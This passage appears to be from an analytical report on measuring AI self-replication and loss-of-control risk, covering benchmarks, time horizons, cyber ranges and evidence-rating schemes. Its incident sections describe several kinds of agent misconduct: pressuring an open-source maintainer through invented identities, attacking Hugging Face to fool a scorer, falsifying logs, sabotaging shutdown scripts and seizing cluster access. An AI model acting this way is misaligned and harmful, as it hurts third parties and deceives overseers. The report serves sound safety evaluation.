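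The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. It did so on the hardest variants of 9 families. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

AISI argued that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it did not claim that a model that can do them all can replicate. An agent might complete each step separately but lose track of the plan when combining them, or make a small early mistake that ruins a later step.

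Failing a test also doesn't prove that a model couldn't replicate in practice. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and a refusal can look the same as an inability in a score. A person could also supply whatever the agent lacks. If a model fails only the identity check, for example, one willing person could complete it. Black and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that replication could soon emerge through improvement in the weak areas "or with human assistance".

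On the illustrative ladder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be at level 1. It would have stayed there even with a perfect score on RepliBench, because level 2 requires two or more steps in sequence and RepliBench tests the steps separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also notes that the benchmark never tests the abilities in a single end-to-end run.

### What ten tries can hide

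Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the agent fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on each try with probability p, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − p)^10. This equals 50% when 1 − p is the tenth root of 0.5, or about 0.933, which makes p about 0.067. An agent can therefore reach 50% pass@10 on a task while failing about 14 of every 15 tries.

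| Success per try | Pass@10 if tries are independent |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 6.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 runs, the estimated pass@10 is 76%. Putting the observed 10% straight into the first formula would give 65%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

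Whether pass@10 is a sensible standard depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. It is reasonable for an agent looking for a company that will rent it a server, because the agent can keep asking and needs only one to agree. It is far less suitable for taking a model's weights from a guarded server, where the first failed attempt might alert the guards. Testers usually reset everything between runs, but outside a test, a failure can make the next try harder, or easier if the agent learns from it, so the tries are no longer independent.

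The same obstacle can also stop every attempt at a task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 10% of their attempts at a family of ten tasks. One has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every task, so its pass@10 is 65%. The other always solves one task and never solves the other nine, so its average pass@10 is 10%, and its average pass@100 would be the same.

Real agents tend towards the all-or-nothing pattern, in which repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs of the same AI model on the same software task. A standard statistical model that treats runs as independent predicted that all the runs would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 83%. A low average success rate therefore doesn't mean that an agent will succeed if it tries enough times, and a tester who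 wants to know pass@10 should run each task at least ten times instead of calculating it from the average.

### The Fudan trials: replication in one go

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University tested replication as a single task. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. They gave each system ten trials, told it to replicate but not how, and did not intervene while it worked.

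A trial succeeded if separate copies of the model and the agent software were running on the target device and answering queries. The agent had to get through a login, transfer the files, find and install missing software, and start both copies. Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. One success in ten trials was apparently enough for a system to count as capable, a standard about as lenient as pass@10.

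The setup removed several of the obstacles that RepliBench covers.

| Obstacle | RepliBench | Fudan trials |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Take them from a protected server | Already available, because the models were open |
| Finding a machine | Use simulated providers and payments | A target device within reach, behind a login |
| Starting a working copy | Tested separately | Required |
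| Staying in operation | Tested separately | Not required |
| Completing the steps in sequence | Not tested | Required |

These differences explain most of the disagreement with the developers' ratings. OpenAI had tested o1 and o3-mini on tasks related to replication, and Google DeepMind had done the same with Gemini 1.0. Both companies concluded that their models could do only a few of the important parts. Pan and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with their result, since the models they used ranked well below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards.

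They suggested that the choice of agent software might matter, and complained that the companies had not published enough detail about theirs. They may be right that it matters, since their own software prompted the model to state what it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead, which could have helped. They also argued that their task was harder in one respect, because the agent had to make a copy with all its own abilities, which could then go on to copy itself, while some of the companies' tasks only required an agent to install another model.

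But copying o1 would first require getting its weights out of OpenAI's servers. Pan and colleagues chose open models mainly because a system that depends on a company's servers stops working, along with its copy, when the company turns them off. This was sensible for their experiment, but they did not test the obstacle most relevant to o1. Their claim to have followed "the same evaluation protocol" as the companies is therefore misleading. The companies' low ratings can be correct even if the Fudan successes are real.

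Giving the agent its weights in these trials is still realistic for open models, because anyone can download them. However, the trials don't test whether such an agent could pay for machines and keep them once somebody objects.

The 11 systems' rating on the illustrative ladder depends on how its author divides the path to harm into steps. If copying is one step, they are at level 1. If the login, the transfer and the installation are separate steps, the systems have completed a short sequence without help, which is more than level 2 requires. If a running copy is the end of the path, they are at level 3. An evaluator should therefore fix the list of steps before seeing any results, and publish it with the rating.

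Later tests have filled some of the gaps. *SOCK* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for leaving out persistence and the cost of computing, and grades agents on both replication and persistence. Across eight leading models, efficiency affected the results more than raw ability. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports the first test to combine breaking into a machine with making a full working copy of the model there. It therefore covers more of the steps to self-replication than the Fudan trials, where the target device was already accessible.

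*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) measures behaviour more than ability. It put 21 agents into realistic work settings without directly telling them to replicate, and measured how much they overused the option to copy themselves. It found that the risk was widespread but depended strongly on the setting. An agent could do badly on this test and well on RepliBench, or the reverse, so the ladder needs separate columns for the two sets of results, one for ability and one for behaviour.

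### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures general skill rather than any particular step of replication. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a figure for 80% success.

METR begins by paying software engineers to attempt each task. It typically gets about four attempts per task and averages the times of the successful ones, using a geometric mean. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

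ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for a more capable model, and β shows how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is

t = 2^(α/β)

With t in minutes, an imaginary agent with α = 5.53 and β = 0.7 has a horizon of 2^7.9 minutes, or about four hours. The same curve gives its chances of success at other task lengths.

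| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

This agent has a four-hour horizon at 50% success but only a one-hour horizon at 80%. For judging danger, even the four-hour figure may be too low, because an agent may get several tries. The curve gives it a 6.7% chance of completing a 54-hour task on one try, so it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The real gain would probably be smaller, because repeated runs often fail together.

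*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives METR's latest figures. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

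One reason is that the tests have been running out of tasks that agents fail. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks. The estimates changed only modestly, with most falling within the old margins of error, but newer models were soon near the upper limit of that set as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

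The interval is so wide because a tester needs failures as well as successes to find the 50% point. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours and an agent completes 90% of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on how steeply the curve falls past 16 hours, where there are no tasks. With β = 1 the horizon is about 73 hours, and with β = 0.5 it is about 336. Testers call such a set *saturated*, meaning that the best agents do so well on it that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

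The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of skilled work. The relationship between length and difficulty might also be different for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the pattern found so far will continue beyond 30 hours.

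The trend is steadier than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were more sensitive, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value behind the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A measured horizon of 27 hours is therefore not clearly over a 24-hour threshold, though there is no doubt that horizons are getting longer.

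Horizon estimates also depend on tasks that a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in METR's November update that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent trying to survive on its own would face many decisions with no set answer, such as which work to take on or whom to trust, so its software horizon may overstate how long it could manage.

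A 27-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks would, by itself, leave an agent at level 0 on the illustrative ladder, because those tasks aren't steps toward escape. It is still a good reason to test the agent on the steps toward escape soon.

### When agents outgrow the tests

AISI has had a similar problem with its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had limited it to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its results were still improving as it approached that limit, so its score partly reflected the limit AISI had chosen.

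AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no such path, and the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way in.

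On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
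| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, and AISI thinks its results support that rating.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. That is the right choice for a test of ability, but other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No defenders were watching the network or responding to the models, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

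Repeated runs reduce only some of this uncertainty. Twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, but only for this network under these conditions. If the setup error was present throughout, it gave every run the same advantage, and AISI would have to correct it and test again to find out how the models would do without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was still difficult, at least for a slightly older model.

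Breaking into a network could help an agent obtain computing power or a model's weights, so Zero Energy gives some indication of how much models have progressed since RepliBench, when realistic defences around weights still stopped the best models. However, the tasks are different, and Zero Energy did not require a model to copy itself or stay in operation. Success on it is strong evidence for level 1 of the illustrative ladder but provides no evidence about the rest of the chain.

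AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once a model passes a test every time, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability. AISI could use RepliBench to argue that models in 2025 probably couldn't replicate because they failed some of the tasks, but it can't make that argument about a model that passes them all. An evaluator can report such a result as "at least level 1" and should say that the test was saturated, so that readers don't assume the agent can do no more than the test measured. Replacing the test also takes time. At METR's current rate of doubling, software horizons grow about 2.6-fold in the five months that AISI spent on Zero Energy, so a range that is slightly too hard for the models available when work on it begins may be easy by the time it is ready.

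## Sorting evidence by the conditions in which it was gathered

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in every attempt, but AISI had built the network, set the task and posted no defenders. The same success would be stronger evidence on a real company's network with AISI watching, and stronger still if the model had broken in without anyone asking it to or knowing about it. If an evaluator records all three cases as "can break into hardened networks", readers can't tell which conditions the model succeeded under.

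A finding about an agent should therefore be labeled with the conditions in which its evidence was gathered. Like the illustrative ladder, the four labels below are a working tool and not a published standard.

| Condition | What is on record | What would move a finding to the next condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | No demonstration, either because tests found none or because nobody tested | A clear demonstration in a sandbox |
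| Constrained | Behaviour in a sandbox or with simulated services | The same behaviour on real systems, in an authorised test, with people watching who could stop it |
| Supervised | Behaviour on real systems in such a test | An incident in which the agent does it without permission and without anyone watching closely enough to stop it |
| Unsupervised | Behaviour that nobody had authorised and nobody was watching closely enough to stop | None; the remaining question is how long it could last |

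The labels apply to findings rather than agents, so one agent can have several. The evidence that an agent can copy itself might be labeled "constrained" while the evidence that it breaks into other people's computers is labeled "unsupervised," and nobody may have tested whether it can earn money.

### Unobserved: tested and not seen, or never tested

A blank in a table of results can mean either that testers looked for a behaviour in many runs and didn't find it, or that nobody looked. An evaluator should write "not seen in 30 runs" or "never tested" instead, because only the first is evidence about the agent.

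Even 30 clean runs prove less than one might expect. As with pass@k, if a behaviour has probability p in each independent run, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A tester can ask how high p could be before a clean record became surprising, counting anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 10%.

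| Runs without the behaviour | Highest rate not ruled out | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The rule also works only if the tester notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the monitoring catches only half of all cases, 30 apparently clean runs are consistent with a true rate as high as about 20%. Thirty runs of one task are weak evidence about other tasks, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

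Rare behaviours matter when a developer runs many agents. A behaviour that appears in one run in 1,000 has a 97% chance of going unseen in 30 runs, but a developer who runs 20,000 agents should expect about 20 cases.

A lack of public reports may also mean that someone knows about an incident and hasn't disclosed it. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, making some edits in May under a name that imitated its administrator's. The news came out in September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months, so an outside evaluator who searched the public record in the meantime would have found nothing.

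### What sandboxes and supervised tests can establish

RepliBench and most of the other tests in the previous section provide constrained evidence. They can show that an agent can complete a step in an environment the tester designed, but not that it could do so against a real company's defences.

Evidence gathered under constraints is weaker still on what an agent would choose to do, since small changes to the set-up can change its behaviour a lot. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a sandbox experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told the models it tested more clearly that shutdown took priority, sabotage became rarer, but some models still did it. The paper also cites evidence that models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, so good behaviour in a sandbox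 may not carry over to real use.

To gather supervised evidence, a tester might get a cloud provider's consent, give an agent a real payment card with a small balance, and watch, ready to shut the agent down, while it tries to rent a server. Success would show that the agent can handle the provider's actual website and checks. The tester would also know how many attempts the agent made and have a full record of each.

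But the tester supplied the card and the permission, so the test can't show whether the agent would rent a server unasked. It also can't show how long the agent would last, because the tester will end the run. No tester can authorise some steps, such as stealing a model from a company that hasn't agreed to take part. Evidence on those steps is likely to come from constrained tests and then from unsupervised agents, with no stage in between.

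Evidence from unsupervised use shows whether an agent will take a harmful action on real systems without permission. It often gives a poor estimate of how frequently the agent will do so, because nobody planned the event as an experiment. Investigators may not know how many opportunities the agent had, and its records may be incomplete. A hundred sandbox runs can therefore give a better estimate of the rate than one escape, even though the escape is more alarming.

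The four labels don't cover every case, because permission and supervision don't always go together. An owner might let an agent buy servers overnight while everyone sleeps, or an operator might notice an agent going beyond its permissions and let it continue. In such cases an evaluator should record both whether anyone had authorised the action and whether anyone could have stopped it in time. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why both are needed.

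### AISI's July evaluations

In July 2026, while comparing an old cyber range with a new one, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off to find out the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope.

In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public offers of collaboration and instructions for reusing its accounts, which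 later agents found and followed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The five other models' clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If they shared their 44 runs equally, each had about nine. A model that overstepped in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would have about a 12% chance of not overstepping in any of nine runs. The 21% is uncertain because the runs were not independent. AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what others had left behind.

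This could reasonably be called supervised evidence. AISI authorised the test, opened the internet connection on purpose and ran everything on its own machines. It ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It also stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox.

AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but the agents also used it to try to deceive strangers. This behaviour lasted from July 25 to July 28. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation, though its general security monitoring eventually detected unusual data leaving the system. By then, nobody at AISI could prevent the attempt, so a maintainer had to reject the malicious code.

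The 19 actions are therefore unsupervised evidence, even though they happened during an authorised test. The agents' progress through the simulated networks is still constrained evidence, so the two need separate labels.

AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and the results of its analysis so far are mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it showed less willingness to harm people, but it was no less dangerous to the maintainer. Either way, its behaviour is at level 4 on the illustrative ladder, because it took unauthorised action on real systems and the action ended once AISI stepped in.

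AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Some results it recorded as "tested and not seen" could change.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's incident in the same month was much larger. On July 7, the company restarted its cybersecurity tests of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it didn't intend to release. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

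Many ExploitGym tasks were ones that nobody could complete. The developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on a shared internal service, where other agents found it. The service became a message board, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They reached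 its production systems and took private data and code. The internal model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

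METR used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels could overlap: 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. When the tools picked one main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

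The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained a flag, so the attack gained them nothing. They could have submitted the flags they had generated and received full marks.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused to take part, according to OpenAI. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

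### Falsified records and a late discovery

The same mistaken belief about the scorer led agents to try to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those METR examined, an agent made the record of a command or its result misleading. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". METR saw no agent succeed in removing earlier evidence from the main record.

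The agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, and they rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but a false record can mislead a human investigator just as well. METR's automated search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that started the main board, and subtler changes would be harder to find. Evaluators who rely on an agent's logs need a second source, such as the records of the company it attacked.

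Nobody at OpenAI deliberately stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why but suspects some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its role about a week after the breach. In the meantime, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The sudden stop on July 12 also leaves open whether the agents could have withstood a determined effort to remove them.

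The attack is clearly unsupervised evidence, but an earlier episode is harder to label. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity on June 27. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the same internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

People had therefore seen unauthorised behaviour and let it continue when they could have ended it. This case is neither clearly supervised nor clearly unsupervised. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the message board was, even after a more serious alert in July. Supervision requires people to watch and to know what would be a reason to stop.

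Thirty clean runs would also have been a poor guide to this incident. The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but these agents influenced one another. The main board began with one agent's message, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on it when the attack began soon joined in. Testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that appears only when many agents can communicate.

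### Limits of the outside investigation

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had planned for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. OpenAI set the period they would cover, June 26 to July 13, which excluded most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

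The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had made it inaccessible after the incident. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of collecting it themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that the text points out every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the possibility that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

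The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no specific case of lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

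A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that this method would fail badly against a truly dangerous model. That seems right, and it weakens the findings about motive and concealment more than the finding that the breach happened. Hugging Face and OpenAI have each published their own account of the breach, so that finding doesn't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. An evaluator can be confident that agents broke in, fairly confident that they were trying to beat the scorer, and much less confident that none of them hid anything important.

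### Faulty tests or rogue models?

Some critics think these incidents reveal more about the tests than about the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mitchell worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Techdirt also objects to the word "rogue." O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, blames flaws in the evaluations.

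A lot of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, large budgets and fewer safeguards than its public products have. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. After its own incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

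Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the models are also a problem. Agents at several developers repeatedly took routes their operators hadn't authorised when those routes looked useful. Hobbhahn points out that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and still can't. Scientific American also mentions that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

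Mitchell's summary is too simple, for two reasons. AISI found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into one program through one specified flaw, but they broke into another company instead. The agents had discussed that restriction at length and worked hard to get around it.

The two explanations are compatible, because a faulty set-up can give an agent a reason and an opportunity to overstep, while the model's training affects whether it does. When the level records what an agent did, the cause does not change it, because an agent that took unauthorised action on real systems did so even if its test was badly designed.

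The cause matters much more for predicting ordinary use, and the 100-fold reduction is the critics' best evidence. But the reduction doesn't make the risk negligible at scale, because a single agent was enough to start the main message board. If 5% of agents compromised infrastructure without the usual safeguards, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.05%, or about 10 agents in every 20,000.

OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," said Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's own analysis supports this, since the company found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the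 outside investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI uses the same term.

### Warning levels based on where behaviour appears

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a set of warning levels in February 2026 that also sorts evidence by where it comes from. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed the approach from intelligence agencies, which track signs of an approaching threat. They list seven signs that people might be losing control of AI:

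- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- skilful pursuit of the wrong goal
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

The level depends mostly on where such signs have appeared and how often.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
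| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that agree on one sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more signs together, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems actively undermining safety mechanisms |
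| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

Ability plays only a small part in these levels, although the upper ones mention growing sophistication and a capacity for autonomous operation. A mediocre customer-service agent that misled people in the same way at several companies could justify level 3. A far more capable agent that had completed the whole chain on the illustrative ladder, but only in a sandbox, would justify no more than level 1 based on where it had been observed. The levels are better suited to describing the state of the whole field than to rating one model.

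Level 0 has the same ambiguity as "unobserved", because a field in which nobody tests anything would stay there. More research can also raise the level even if the systems don't change, since several studies that agree are enough for level 2. The authors take no position on the current level, but they write that all seven signs have already appeared in "production deployments" (systems in ordinary use), which seems to rule out levels 0 and 1.

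The two July incidents pose a more serious problem. Both began in controlled evaluations, which suggests level 1, but what happened next points to level 4. The Hugging Face attack reached a real company's production systems, and agents disguised some of what they were doing there. The Mythos 5 agent deceived a maintainer, tried to manipulate that person and sought human help without permission, so it arguably showed three signs in one case.

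The wording doesn't settle the matter, because it is unclear whether one item on the level 4 list is enough or several must occur together. It also doesn't distinguish where an agent runs from where its actions take effect. That distinction made little difference while agents stayed inside their tests, but in July the agents in a laboratory affected people outside it.

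## Telling a brief escape from lasting operation outside human control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into another company's servers, but the models running them never left OpenAI's servers. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that if all else had failed, someone could have found the machines holding the weights and unplugged them. The agents didn't copy the weights, look for other computers to run on or do anything else that would have made sense if they were trying to survive.

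An agent can do harm on real systems and still stop when its operator switches off the machines, so the top of an autonomy scale needs its own criteria. Skill at breaking into networks is a poor guide to *durability*, which is how well unauthorised operation would survive people's attempts to find and end it. A much less skilful agent might be harder to get rid of if it had copies on computers in several countries.

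Level 5 of the illustrative ladder requires an agent to still be running after a serious attempt to stop it, but doesn't specify who has to make the attempt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control by whether the operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". An agent beyond its operator's control might still be on one rented server that the hosting company could turn off in a minute. *Sovereign Agents* (2026), a paper on decentralised AI, sets a higher bar by requiring that no single party can end the agent's operation. An evaluator could turn these differences into a rough measure.

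| Who could end the operation | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator alone | The agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Another single party | An escaped copy on one company's rented server |
| Several parties acting together | Copies spread across hosting companies and countries |
| Nobody, in practice | Copies that spread faster than people can remove them |

Only the top row has a known example. The measure also depends on somebody knowing about the agent, but an agent could last a long time simply because nobody has noticed it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories rushed to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. Evaluators should therefore assess separately how well an agent could hide and how well it could survive attempts to stop it once people had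 found it.

### What an agent would need in order to last

To operate for long outside its developer's control, an agent would need its own copy of the weights, computing power to run it, income to pay for that power and a way to withstand shutdown. Tests and incidents have involved parts of each requirement.

| Need | In sandboxes and simulations | On real systems, without permission |
|---|---|---|
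| Copy of the weights | Taken from lightly guarded servers; copied freely when the model was open | Not attempted in the Hugging Face attack |
| Computing power | Rented from simulated providers | Taken from the agents' own developers |
| Income | Obtained from simulated people | Not shown in the July incidents |
| Resistance to shutdown | A shutdown script sabotaged | A message channel rebuilt after its removal |

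Obtaining the weights is probably the hardest part of lasting operation outside human control for an agent built on a closed model, but it is no obstacle for one built on an open model. A durability rating for one kind of model therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

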